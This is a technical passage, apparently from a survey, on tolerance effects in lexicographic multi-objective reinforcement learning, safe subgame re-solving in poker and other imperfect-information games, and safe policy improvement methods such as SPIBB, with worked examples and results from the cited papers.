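$$\Delta_i=\Big\{a\in\Delta_{i-1} : Q_i(s,a)\ge\max_{a'\in\Delta_{i-1}}Q_i(s,a')-\tau\Big\}$$

Apart from occasional exploration, the agent picks at random from the last set. The tolerance $\tau$ is necessary because learned estimates almost never tie exactly. Suppose two actions have estimates of 1.00 and 0.99 for the first reward, and 0 and 5 for the second. With $\tau=0.05$, both pass the first filter and the agent takes the second action. With $\tau=0.001$, only the first action passes, so the second reward has no influence on the choice.

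The algorithm converges to an optimal policy if, among other conditions, the tolerance $\tau$ is smaller than the smallest difference in true value between any two actions. Skalse and colleagues call this condition strong because that difference is usually unknown in advance. The minimum presumably covers only actions whose values differ, since exact ties would violate the condition as written, yet the second reward matters only when there are ties. For larger tolerances, they prove that the final shortfall on each of the first two rewards is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, a tolerance of 0.01 allows a shortfall of up to 1. They prove no such bound for later rewards.

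The filter could not protect a coin flip at the T-maze junction. If the returns in the left and right T-mazes were the first two rewards, only the left turn would survive the first filter. Their other algorithm suits the problem better, because it adjusts the weights $w$ of a policy that may randomise. For reward $i$ it solves

$$\max_w K_i(w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad K_j(w)\ge k_j-\tau\ \text{ for all } j<i$$

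where $K_j$ is the objective for reward $j$ and $k_j$ the level already reached. Lagrange multipliers enforce the constraints. The algorithm doesn't wait for one objective to finish before it starts the next. It trains on all of them at once, with slower learning rates for lower priorities, and shrinks $\tau$ towards zero. To protect covered levels, one would make the return on each of them a high-priority objective and the worst case on the rest the last one.

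Skalse and colleagues point out that their methods make the final policy safe but not the intermediate policies. Exact freezing protects the covered levels throughout training.

If the tolerance $\tau$ is above zero, optimizing a later objective will use all of it whenever doing so improves that objective. In the six-level game with $\theta_7$ added, the agent plays A half the time on observation $z$. A tolerance of 0.1 lets it play A 55% of the time, which lowers regret in $\theta_7$ from 0.30 to 0.27 and raises regret in $\theta_5$ from 1.0 to 1.1. If the tolerance in the next round were measured from this new policy, regret in $\theta_5$ could rise to 1.2. Measuring it from the original policy in every round prevents the allowed increases from adding up.

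### When a small early error grows

A tolerance can also change the results of later stages by much more than its own size. *Lexicographic Optimization* (Abernethy, Schapire and Syed, 2024) studies a staged algorithm that raises the lowest component of a vector as far as possible, then the second-lowest, and so on, with an error of up to $\varepsilon$ at each stage. The components could be an agent's returns on different levels.

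One of their constructions, with numbers filled in, has two policies and all blends of them. Policy P returns 0.01, 0.01 and 1 on three levels, and policy Q returns 0, 0.67 and 0.67. P is the lexicographic optimum because its worst return is higher. But if the first stage has a tolerance of 0.01, Q also passes, and the second stage picks it because its second-lowest return is much higher. The highest return then falls from 1 to 0.67, a drop 33 times the tolerance. I would prefer Q anyway, since it gives up 0.01 on one level and gains 0.66 on another. The lexicographic rule is fragile here because it gives absolute priority to a trivial difference in the worst case.

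A smaller tolerance helps in this example. At 0.001, the first stage accepts only blends with at most 10% of Q, and the highest return stays at about 0.97. Abernethy and colleagues call a set of vectors stable if the result approaches the optimum as the tolerance goes to zero, and they prove that every convex polytope is stable. A convex polytope is the set of all blends of finitely many points, so the theorem covers an agent that can randomise freely among finitely many policies. It doesn't establish how small the tolerance must be. If P's two low returns were 0.0001, the first stage would accept Q even at a tolerance of 0.0001.

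Sets with curved surfaces can be unstable. One of their examples is a convex set in three dimensions whose lexicographic optimum is $(0,0,1)$. For every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 it also contains

$$\left(-\varepsilon^2,\ \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2},\ \tfrac34\right)$$

and the staged algorithm with tolerance $\varepsilon$ may return this point. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ the lowest component is off by one millionth and the highest by a quarter. Reducing the tolerance further does not help, because the highest component is $\tfrac34$ for every positive $\varepsilon$. They also find instability in a set made of just two line segments, which is not convex. A neural network with a fixed number of weights generally cannot produce every blend of its own policies, so the theorem about polytopes does not cover it.

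This problem can affect the third-lowest component and those after it, but never the second-lowest, because a looser first stage only gives the second stage more options. This is probably also why Skalse and colleagues could bound the shortfall on only two rewards. In 2023 Hartman and colleagues proved that small errors always leave the staged algorithm close to an optimum. Abernethy and colleagues explain that this does not contradict these results, because the two papers define closeness differently.

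One can also avoid stages by minimising $\sum_i e^{-cx_i}$, where $x_i$ are the components. When $c$ is large, the lowest component dominates the sum, and vectors with the same lowest component are ranked by their next-lowest. Abernethy and colleagues prove that if the set is stable, the minimiser approaches the lexicographic optimum as $c$ grows. The two lowest components are never more than $(\ln n)/c$ below their values at the optimum, where $n$ is the number of components, but the others can stay far below theirs until $c$ is arbitrarily large.

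The entropy term in NCC, the curriculum by Monette and colleagues, leads to the same kind of sum. If the adversary always plays its best reply and has no minimum probabilities, the agent in effect minimises $\sum_\theta e^{\text{Regret}_\theta/\alpha}$. In the three-level family this sum is lowest at pure C for any positive $\alpha$, so in theory the agent needs no second round, but in practice it would hardly ever see level 3. With $\alpha=0.032$ and a policy that mixes A and B evenly, the adversary chooses level 3 about one six-millionth as often as level 1.

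### What each constraint demands

Exact freezing is easy to verify. It holds by construction if the program stores the old policies. If the program uses a single network instead, it can compare action probabilities directly, without sampling error.

Estimating performance on a long level usually takes repeated runs. When returns are +1 or −1 with equal probability, 400 runs give a standard error of 0.05. ReMiDi's first three buffers hold 768 levels in the maze experiments, so checking every level once at that precision would take about 307,000 runs. Even if nothing had changed, about 17 levels would appear worse by more than two standard errors. Checking only the average over all levels would take far fewer runs but could miss the most important damage, as in the T-mazes. The check is simpler when a few numbers summarise everything worth protecting, as an opponent's values do in card games.

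Freezing also protects performance on levels that training has never produced. Suppose the three-level family has a fourth level that looks like the others, where A and B have a regret of 0 and C has a regret of 3. The even mix still has a worst-case regret of 1. In the exact game with a performance constraint, the adversary can pick level 4, so the agent plays C only one time in seven, for a regret of 0.43 on both level 3 and level 4. But if the level generator has not yet produced level 4, the agent switches to C entirely and its worst-case regret rises to 3. A frozen policy keeps its regret of 0 on level 4 because it acts as before on every level that looks the same.

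## Re-solving part of a game without weakening the whole strategy

Poker programs give a practical example of protecting values while leaving actions free. Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em has about $10^{161}$ decision points, far too many to solve in full. Researchers therefore compute a blueprint, a strategy for the whole game, usually by solving a smaller version that groups similar hands and allows only a few bet sizes. During a hand, the program re-solves the part of the game it has reached, in finer detail, and plays the new strategy there, leaving the blueprint unchanged everywhere else. This is called subgame solving. Researchers usually measure its success by exploitability, the amount a best-responding opponent gains against a strategy beyond the value of the game.

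In chess or Go, a program can solve the position on the board and ignore the rest of the game. In poker, players have hidden cards, so the best way to play a subgame depends on what the opponent could have earned by not entering it.

### Coin Toss

Brown and Sandholm (2017) show this with a small zero-sum game in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*. Bob sees how a fair coin has landed, and Alice doesn't. Bob can sell the coin, which earns him 0.50 after heads and −0.50 after tails, or he can play. If he plays, Alice either guesses the side or forfeits. Bob loses 1 if she guesses right and wins 1 if she guesses wrong or forfeits.

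Alice does best by guessing heads 25% of the time and tails 75%. Playing then earns Bob 0.50 after heads and −0.50 after tails, the same as selling, so he averages 0. She can't push him lower because he can always sell. If the two sale prices were swapped, she should guess heads 75% of the time, even though the game after Bob decides to play would be the same.

Suppose the blueprint has Alice guess heads half the time, guess tails a quarter of the time and forfeit the rest of the time. Bob's best reply is to sell after heads and play after tails, which earns him 0.50 in both cases, so her exploitability is 0.50. The blueprint also has Bob play three-quarters of the time after heads and half the time after tails.

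The naive way to re-solve Alice's guess is to assume that Bob has followed his blueprint so far. When he plays, the chance of heads is then

$$\frac{3/4}{3/4+1/2}=0.6$$

and her best guess is always heads. But once she always guesses heads, Bob can sell after heads for 0.50 and play only after tails, where he wins 1. His average rises to 0.75, so re-solving has made Alice more exploitable than the blueprint did. The calculation treated Bob's earlier behaviour as fixed, although he is free to change it. Brown and Sandholm call this method unsafe subgame solving.

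### Two gadget games

A gadget game adds an artificial opening move to the subgame that lets the opponent change what he did earlier. An entry point is a situation that Bob can tell apart from the others at the start of the subgame. Coin Toss has two entry points, heads and tails.

In the resolving gadget, which Neil Burch and colleagues introduced in 2014, chance picks the entry point using the probabilities of chance's and Alice's earlier moves, but not Bob's. Bob then either enters the subgame or declines and receives what he could have earned from that entry point by playing his best against the blueprint. In Coin Toss, this is 0 after heads and 0.50 after tails. If Alice always guessed heads, as in the naive answer, Bob would enter after tails and earn 1, so that answer doesn't solve this game. Her solutions are the strategies that hold Bob to at most the amounts he gets by declining.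 If she never forfeits, she can guess heads with any probability from 1/2 to 3/4. The blueprint, which includes forfeits, is also a solution.

In the max-margin gadget, Bob chooses the entry point himself, and his payoff is measured relative to what the blueprint allowed him there. Alice's margin at an entry point is how far she lowers Bob's value below that amount, and she maximizes her smallest margin. If she guesses heads with probability $h$ and never forfeits, her margins are $2h-1$ after heads and $1.5-2h$ after tails. The smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at $h=\tfrac58$, where both are 0.25.

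| Alice's strategy | Guess heads | Guess tails | Forfeit | Bob's value from playing after heads | After tails | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Naive re-solving | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Max-margin | 5/8 | 3/8 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Optimal | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

Neither gadget can find the optimal strategy, because under that strategy Bob earns 0.50 by playing after heads, while under the blueprint he earned 0. But this increase doesn't hurt Alice, since Bob can earn the same 0.50 by selling.

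Brown and Sandholm's method, Reach subgame solving, uses this slack. When Bob plays after heads against the blueprint, he passes up 0.50, and they call the difference between that and his value from playing a gift. The method adds the gift to the value Alice may allow him at that entry point. With a limit of 0.50 at both entry points, any heads probability from 1/4 to 3/4 solves the resolving gadget, so the optimal strategy becomes a solution. The max-margin version picks 1/2, which has an exploitability of 0.25.

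Alice must not count the same gift twice. Suppose that after Bob plays, a second, public coin flip decides which of two identical subgames follows. She could let him earn 1 after heads in one subgame and 0 in the other, or 0.50 in both. If she solved each subgame separately and allowed him 1 in both, he would earn 1 by playing and only 0.50 by selling.

### Why the result is no more exploitable than the blueprint

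Let $\sigma$ be Alice's blueprint, and let $\sigma'$ be the strategy that uses the gadget's solution inside the subgame and $\sigma$ elsewhere. Let $V_\sigma(s)$ be the most Bob can earn on average against $\sigma$ from entry point $s$ onwards. The proof has two steps.

The first step is to show that $V_{\sigma'}(s)\le V_\sigma(s)$ at every entry point. In the resolving gadget, Bob can earn $V_\sigma(s)$ at each entry point $s$ by declining, and Alice can prevent him from earning more by playing the blueprint. The value of the gadget game is therefore what Bob earns by always declining. If a strategy of Alice's allowed him more at some entry point, he could enter there, decline everywhere else and earn more than this value, so that strategy could not be part of an equilibrium. In the max-margin gadget, the blueprint gives a margin of zero everywhere, so the best smallest margin is at least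 zero.

The second step carries these limits over to the whole game. Take any strategy $\rho$ for Bob. Let $\rho_s$ be the probability that his own choices lead to $s$, and $w_s$ the probability that chance and Alice's earlier choices do. Let $O(\rho)$ be what he earns outside the subgame, which is the same against $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$. Then

$$u(\rho,\sigma')\;\le\;O(\rho)+\sum_s w_s\rho_sV_{\sigma'}(s)\;\le\;O(\rho)+\sum_s w_s\rho_sV_{\sigma}(s)\;\le\;\max_{\rho'}u(\rho',\sigma)$$

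The last inequality holds because Bob could follow $\rho$ up to the subgame and then play his best reply to the blueprint. So he can earn no more against the new strategy than he could against the blueprint.

*Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) also gives a lower bound on the improvement. If $\rho$ is Bob's best reply to $\sigma'$, exploitability falls by at least $\sum_s w_s\rho_s\big(V_\sigma(s)-V_{\sigma'}(s)\big)$. Margins therefore contribute to the bound only at entry points that Bob's best reply uses. In Coin Toss, Bob's best reply to the max-margin strategy is to play only after tails, which comes up half the time and has a margin of 0.25. The bound is 0.125, and exploitability falls by exactly that amount, from 0.50 to 0.375.

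### How the constraint differs from the refined game

In both the refined game's theorem and this proof, the old strategy remains available, so the new game's solution cannot be worse than the old strategy as measured in the new game. To protect what the old strategy had secured, the refined game freezes actions, whereas a gadget game lets Alice change every action inside the subgame and keeps only an upper limit on Bob's payoff.

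| | Refined game | Resolving gadget | Max-margin gadget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen actions | On every trajectory that a covered level can produce | Everywhere outside the subgame | Everywhere outside the subgame |
| Protected values | Regret on each covered level, as a result of the freeze | Bob's value at each entry point, which may fall but not rise | The same |
| The opponent's choice | Any uncovered level | Enter or decline | Any entry point |
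| What the player optimises | The worst regret on uncovered levels | Nothing beyond the limits | The smallest improvement on the blueprint |

The resolving gadget's limits are therefore a performance constraint that applies at entry points instead of covered levels. They also take little data to specify, since a poker program needs only one number for each hand the opponent might hold, however many ways there are to play the rest of the game.

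The refined game improves play in situations that the adversary has not used, while subgame solving improves play from the situation just reached. The freeze protects covered levels throughout training, but the limits on Bob's values hold only once the gadget game is solved.

### The stall inside a gadget game

In the resolving gadget, Bob can decline everywhere and never enter the subgame. Alice then has no incentive to play it well, as long as she respects the limits. Minimax regret training stalls in the same way, so its policy can fail in ordinary mazes.

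Kubíček and colleagues illustrate the problem with a modified version of matching pennies. Bob secretly chooses heads or tails, and Alice then calls heads, calls tails or forfeits. She wins 1 if she matches his choice, gets 0 if she calls the wrong side and loses 1 if she forfeits, so forfeiting is always her worst option. Her best strategy is to call each side half the time, which earns her 0.5 on average whatever Bob does.

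Under the blueprint, Alice forfeits half the time and calls heads the other half. The table gives her average payoff under four strategies, each written as the probabilities of forfeit, heads and tails. Exploitability is 0.5 minus the lower of the two payoffs.

| Strategy | Bob chose heads | Bob chose tails | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Always heads (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
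| Max-margin (0, 0.75, 0.25) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Even mix (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

All four strategies solve the resolving gadget, because each earns Alice at least 0 against heads and at least −0.5 against tails. A solver might therefore return any of them, including the blueprint, which forfeits needlessly.

The max-margin gadget has a single solution, which improves both payoffs by 0.75. This solution never forfeits, but it isn't the best strategy. The blueprint did 0.5 better against heads than against tails, and raising both payoffs equally preserves that gap. The even mix improves the payoff against heads by only 0.5, so it isn't a solution to the max-margin gadget. Researchers had widely regarded max-margin as the better of the two gadgets, but Kubíček and colleagues use examples like this to show that it can exclude every good solution that the resolving gadget allows.

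Both gadgets can fail in the same game. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose that Bob moves first in secret and Alice's blueprint always plays rock. The blueprint wins 1 against scissors, and only rock can do that. A strategy that does no worse at every entry point must therefore always play rock, so Bob can beat it every time with paper. Limiting values here restricts Alice as much as freezing her actions would, because she must keep her full win against scissors, which a sensible opponent would never play against her.

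### Gadget game sequential equilibrium

Kubíček and colleagues use the tiny mistakes of sequential equilibrium only at Bob's opening move in the gadget. He must choose each option there with probability at least $\varepsilon$ times some prior probability, and a gadget game sequential equilibrium is a limit of the resulting equilibria as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. Full sequential equilibrium would require mistakes at every decision in the subgame, which tends to make the computation numerically unstable.

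Standard solvers need only small changes. In a linear program, Alice maximises the value of the gadget game plus $\varepsilon$ times the prior-weighted sum of her values at the entry points. In counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the iterative method behind most poker programs, one mixes a little of the prior into Bob's opening choice.

Kubíček and colleagues suggest basing the prior on how often Bob's blueprint would lead him to each entry point. Naive re-solving was unsafe because it assumed Bob would reach the entry points with these frequencies. The same assumption is safe in the refined gadget because the prior is used only to choose among strategies that already respect the limits.

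In the matching game, the refinement removes the forfeits, because forfeiting lowers Alice's expected payoff if Bob enters even rarely, but it does not always select the even mix of heads and tails. If the prior gives heads a probability of 60%, Alice's best reply to Bob's rare entries is to always call heads, which leaves her exploitability at 0.5. With an even prior, every mix of heads and tails is a solution.

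Coin Toss shows that a poor prior may not reduce exploitability at all. In his blueprint, Bob plays more often after heads than after tails, in a ratio of 60 to 40, so the tie-break favours guessing heads as often as the limits allow, which is three-quarters of the time. This strategy has an exploitability of 0.50, the same as the blueprint. A prior weighted towards tails would select an even guess, with an exploitability of 0.25. Kubíček and colleagues prove that every solution of a gadget game has a refined solution at least as good for Alice at every entry point, but the theorem guarantees only that some prior produces it.

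They tested the refinement in three small games: Leduc hold'em (poker with a six-card deck), Liar's Dice, and Goofspiel (in which players bid cards for prizes). In each game they took 25 blueprints from different stages of a CFR run and 20 random ones. They re-solved the subgames at a chosen depth and computed the exploitability of the combined strategy.

Adding a prior never increased exploitability compared with the unrefined solution and often reduced it, sometimes by more than 50%. The resolving gadget gained the most. It often did worse than max-margin without a prior, but did better than max-margin in Leduc hold'em with one. Naive re-solving worked well from poor blueprints but got worse as the blueprints improved. The resolving gadget with the blueprint as prior performed about as well as naive re-solving and kept its guarantee, so the failure in Coin Toss seems uncommon in these games.

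CFR converges more slowly with the refined resolving gadget, but stopping early left the refined version no worse than the ordinary one. In matches on larger versions of Goofspiel and Liar's Dice, where a learned value function replaced the end of the game, the refined gadget performed consistently well against the other methods. Naive re-solving did well in Goofspiel and badly in Liar's Dice, and max-margin did the reverse.

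### Poker

Brown and Sandholm measured the same methods on reduced versions of Texas hold'em that still had far more decision points. They built each blueprint by sorting the 1,286,792 card situations that can follow each betting sequence into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 groups and treating the situations in a group alike. Once the shared cards were dealt, the program re-solved the game without grouping. The next table gives exploitability in the larger two-round game, in thousandths of a big blind (a forced opening bet) per hand.

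| Method | 200 groups | 2,000 groups | 30,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| Naive re-solving | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
| Resolving | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 |
| Max-margin | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 |
| Max-margin with gifts | 134.0 | 72.2 | 18.8 |
| Resolving with estimated values | 52.6 | 41.9 | 30.1 |
| The same, with gifts and allowance for error | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 |

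Naive re-solving did far better than the safe methods when starting from the two coarser blueprints. When it started from the best blueprint, it made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable as before. Nobody could have predicted this from the blueprint's quality, or noticed it in a game too large for an exploitability calculation.

The methods in the last two rows lack the strict guarantee. Bob could earn a great deal against a bad blueprint, so limits based on it are loose. Brown and Sandholm replace these limits with estimates of what he would earn if both players played well. Such estimates can be good even when the strategy behind them is poor. In one game, a simplified version 0.02% of the full size gave an estimate of 35 thousandths of a big blind per hand for the second player's winnings, and the true figure was 37. If no estimate is off by more than $\Delta$, max-margin solving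 produces a strategy whose exploitability is within $2\Delta$ of the lowest that any change inside the subgames could achieve. In practice, resolving with estimates did much better than max-margin with estimates.

Exact limits make little sense when the numbers are uncertain. Suppose Bob's estimated limits are 1 at one entry point and 10 at another. One strategy holds him to 0.99 and 9.99, and a second holds him to 1.01 and 0. Only the first meets both limits, although the second exceeds one by just 0.01 and is 10 below the other. The allowance for error in the last row treats each estimate as a random quantity, which lets Alice accept a small excess at one entry point for a large reduction at another. It made the biggest difference with 30,000 groups, where using estimates alone had done worse than plain resolving.

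Re-solving also helps when an opponent makes a bet that the blueprint doesn't include. Earlier programs treated such a bet as the nearest one in the blueprint. In a test where the blueprint lacked bets of three-quarters of the pot, the older approach was exploitable for 1.465 big blinds per hand. Solving a new subgame after each such bet reduced this to between 0.119 and 0.150, depending on the method.

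Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus used these techniques from the third betting round on. In January 2017 it beat four leading specialists by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 120,000 hands. This was the first time a program had defeated top humans at no-limit hold'em. The match tested the whole program, including its blueprint, so it doesn't show how much re-solving contributed.

### Fog-of-War chess

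In Fog-of-War chess, also called dark chess, a player sees only the squares that their own pieces could move to. The gadget games above are hard to build for it because they must include every state consistent with common knowledge: the positions Alice considers possible, the positions Bob might consider possible in any of those, and so on. Texas hold'em has at most about 1.6 million such states, one for each way to deal the private cards. In Fog-of-War chess, Alice alone may consider ten million positions possible, and adding the positions Bob might consider possible in any of those can bring the total to $10^{14}$.

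Zhang and Sandholm (2021), in *Subgame solving without common knowledge*, stop the list early. In the simplest version of their method, 1-KLSS (order-1 knowledge-limited subgame solving), Alice re-solves only the positions that she considers possible. Her strategy stays frozen in situations that she knows she is not in but that Bob cannot rule out. This freeze applies in addition to the gadget's limits on Bob's values.

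The combination is not safe if the player applies it everywhere. In Zhang and Sandholm's counterexample, Alice privately receives a number from 1 to $N$, then she and Bob each choose heads or tails, and Bob wins if they match. Suppose $N=100$ and her blueprint is to choose heads 52% of the time for every number. For a stake of 1, Bob can win 0.04 per game on average by always choosing heads.

When Alice receives number 37, she treats her behaviour on the other 99 numbers as fixed. Her best correction is to choose tails every time on 37, which lowers her overall share of heads from 52% to about 51.5%. This correction alone would be an improvement. But she would make the same correction after any other number, so her behaviour on the other 99 doesn't stay fixed. She ends up always choosing tails, and Bob can win 1 every game.

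The refined game avoids this because each round starts from the policy that the previous round produced. Zhang and Sandholm's first remedy is similar. Exploitability never rises if each solution permanently replaces the matching part of the blueprint before the next calculation starts. After about four such corrections, Alice's overall share of heads would be close to half, leaving her little to correct. For the full guarantee, she must play the current game with the old blueprint and use the new solution only in later games. Otherwise, Bob's moves would influence which part she re-solves while he is still playing against it.

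A second remedy is to re-solve only in sets of situations that were chosen at random beforehand and do not interfere with one another. Zhang and Sandholm also prove a weaker property that holds without any remedy. If the blueprint is an exact equilibrium strategy, an opponent who plays an equilibrium strategy gains nothing from Alice's use of 1-KLSS. To exploit her, he has to choose a strategy that she could exploit in turn. The theorem doesn't cover the guessing game, because the blueprint there was slightly off equilibrium.

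In experiments, 1-KLSS reduced exploitability in all nine variants of practical games tested, even though the blueprints contained deliberate systematic errors. Exploitability fell from 0.181 to 0.125 in Liar's Dice and from 0.17 to 0 in one version of Goofspiel. It rose only in a toy matching game with 100 numbers, from 0.0013 to 0.0098.

Their Fog-of-War chess program had no blueprint. It searched a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with the chess engine Stockfish. In 2021 it lost 9–1 to the highest-rated human player. Zhang and Sandholm have since built a stronger program, Obscuro, which Kubíček and colleagues cite as superhuman. Obscuro solves both gadget games and uses a heuristic to choose between the two solutions.

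### Reinforcement learning during play

The methods so far store a separate strategy for every situation in the subgame, which limits how large a subgame they can handle. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, instead continue to train a neural network during play. They start with a copy of the blueprint network and repeat four steps until the time for the move runs out:

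1. A second network generates a hidden state that is consistent with what the player has seen.
2. A small temporary network decides whether the opponent enters or declines.
3. The program plays the game out from that state and compares the result with what the opponent would get for declining.
4. It updates the networks, giving the run less weight if the opponent would probably have declined.

This imitates the resolving gadget without building it. The payoff for declining is the network's estimate of the opponent's value when both sides follow the blueprint. The program has neither the opponent's best-response value nor a fully converged solution, both of which the strict guarantee would require.

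A penalty on KL divergence from the blueprint offers a different kind of protection. Suppose the blueprint for both players has exploitability $\varepsilon$, the penalty has weight $\eta$ and $R$ is the largest payoff. Kubicek and colleagues prove that solving the whole game with this penalty gives an exploitability of at most

$$\varepsilon+R\sqrt{\frac{4\varepsilon}{\eta}}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.02$, $R=1$ and their setting of $\eta=0.2$, the bound is 0.65, more than thirty times the starting value. The bound also applies only when the program solves the whole game. If the program solves one subgame naively, the bound holds within that subgame, but exploitability in the full game can exceed it. In rock-paper-scissors, the penalty kept naive re-solving close to a near-equilibrium blueprint. But when the penalty's reference strategy changed during training, play drifted towards a pure best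 reply that an opponent could exploit.

Kubicek and colleagues also re-solved every decision in small versions of Goofspiel, Leduc hold'em and Battleship, starting from weak, middling and strong blueprints. All methods improved the weak blueprints, and the imitated gadget improved them most. But when it started from the strongest blueprints in Goofspiel and Leduc hold'em, the imitated gadget made play slightly more exploitable. They suggest that training stopped before it converged and that the estimated values and sampled states added noise. A guarantee of doing no worse matters most for strong blueprints, because re-solving can improve them only a little and could weaken them more.

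In larger games, re-solving could only be tested in matches. The opponent was a blueprint from a different training run, which got the same extra computing time to continue its ordinary training. Re-solving won over 80% of games in Battleship. Naive re-solving often did better than the gadget, but a match against one opponent that isn't looking for weaknesses is weak evidence of how exploitable a strategy is.

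After each game, the program discards its updates and returns to the blueprint. In early trials without this reset, training on one subgame changed play in others through the shared weights and made the program worse overall. ReMiDi has the same problem but can't use the reset, because a maze agent has to keep what it learns, whereas a poker or Battleship program needs its new strategy only until the game ends.

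## Guarantees of doing no worse than the old policy, and what errors do to them

The max-margin gadget in poker compares a new strategy with the blueprint at the entry point where the improvement is smallest. Reinforcement learning has a similar comparison for when the environment isn't fully known. For example, a hospital or a shop may have a policy in use and a limited record of its results. It wants a better policy but can't freely try one out, so it wants some assurance that the new policy won't do worse than the old one.

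### Comparing both policies in the same model

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, estimate a model of the environment from such a record. The model gives the probability of each next state after each action, where a state is a situation that the agent observes in full. An error function $e(x,a)$ limits how far the estimated probabilities for action $a$ in state $x$ can be from the true ones. Every model within these limits is plausible, and together they form a set $\Xi$. An adversary picks a model $\xi$ from this set, and the agent solves

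$$\pi_S\in\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\xi\in\Xi}\big(\rho(\pi,\xi)-\rho(\pi_B,\xi)\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the return and $\pi_B$ is the old policy, or baseline. The value of this game is never negative, because the agent can choose $\pi_B$ itself, for which the difference is zero in every model. If the true model $P^\star$ is in $\Xi$, it follows that

$$\rho(\pi_S,P^\star)-\rho(\pi_B,P^\star)\ \ge\ \min_{\xi\in\Xi}\big(\rho(\pi_S,\xi)-\rho(\pi_B,\xi)\big)\ \ge\ 0$$

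so the new policy does at least as well as the old one in reality.

The formula takes both returns from the same model, so it can accept improvements that a common safety test would reject. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, the old policy makes a small mistake in a state that the model describes exactly, then acts optimally in a state whose outcome is very uncertain. The old policy returns 10 in the good case and −10 in the bad one. Correcting the mistake gives 11 and −9, which is better by 1 in both cases. The common test compares the new policy's worst return, −9, with the old policy's best, 10, and rejects the correction. It would also reject the old policy compared with itself, because −10 is less than 10.

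The agent may also have to randomise to guarantee an improvement. Suppose the old policy returns 2 in one plausible model and 1 in another. Action 1 returns 3 and 1, so it improves on the old policy only in the first model. Action 2 returns 2 and 2, so it improves only in the second. Neither action alone guarantees an improvement, but choosing each with probability 0.5 guarantees an expected improvement of 0.5.

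Solving the game exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large instances. Even finding the worst model for one fixed policy is NP-hard, because a change that hurts the new policy may hurt the old one too. Petrik and colleagues therefore propose an approximation that treats the model as exact for the actions the old policy takes, arguing that the record usually contains plenty of data on them. The old policy's return is then the same in every plausible model, so the agent only has to maximise its own worst-case return, which is much easier.

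They tested the approximation on a grid that represents customers using a website and on a battery that buys and sells electricity. On the grid, with few samples, it improved on the baseline far more than the other methods, while a policy optimised for the estimated model alone could be much worse than the baseline. On the battery task it did best in most cases, though these results average only five runs.

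The approximation depends on the old policy being deterministic. If the old policy has some chance of taking every action, treating its actions as exactly known means trusting the whole model. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) raises this objection and adds that the approximation has no formal proof of safety.

Learning can also stall in this game, for the same reason as in the minimax regret game. For example, the plausible models might be a family of T-mazes and ordinary mazes, with an old policy that flips a coin at the T-maze junction and solves no ordinary maze. If the new policy turns left with probability $q$, it improves on the old one by $2q-1$ in the left T-maze and by $1-2q$ in the right one. One of these is always zero or negative, so the adversary can keep the improvement from exceeding zero by using only T-mazes.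 The old policy is therefore a solution, although another solution would solve every ordinary maze.

### Copying the old policy where data are scarce

Laroche and colleagues look for a guarantee that is easier to compute. Their method, SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), counts how often the record contains each action in each state. If the count is below a threshold $N$, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the old one. The new policy gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated return among those that meet the threshold.

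For example, suppose the old policy chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the record contains C only twice. The new policy keeps C at 0.2 and gives the other 0.8 to whichever of A and B looks better. A variant lets the new policy choose C less often than the old policy did, but not more often. It has no proof of safety, but it usually did better in the experiments.

The refined game also freezes action probabilities, but for nearly the opposite reason. It freezes them on covered levels to protect what the policy has already learned there in training, whereas SPIBB freezes them where data is scarce, because a change there could be a mistake that nobody would notice before the policy was in use.

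SPIBB's theorem says that, except with a small probability $\eta$, the new policy's return is at most $\zeta$ below the old one's, where

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{2|X||A|2^{|X|}}{\eta}}\;-\;\big(\rho(\pi,\widehat M)-\rho(\pi_B,\widehat M)\big)$$

Here $|X|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, and the last bracket is the improvement that the estimated model $\widehat M$ predicts. In practice the bound is very loose. One experiment uses a grid with 25 states, 4 actions and $\gamma=0.95$, where the return cannot exceed 1. With $N=20$ and $\eta=0.05$, the first term is about 128. Reducing it to 0.1 would take a threshold $N$ of about 33 million observations for each action in each state.

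The experiments are therefore better evidence of safety than the theorem. In the tasks with a finite number of states, Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for each setting and measured the average return over the worst 1% of runs. On the grid, the old policy returned 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Ordinary learning from the recorded data improved on the old policy on average, but it fairly often produced a very bad policy, even from large datasets, because the old policy took some actions so rarely that one or two lucky outcomes could make them look excellent. The SPIBB variant's average return was higher than the old policy's even over its worst 1% of runs.

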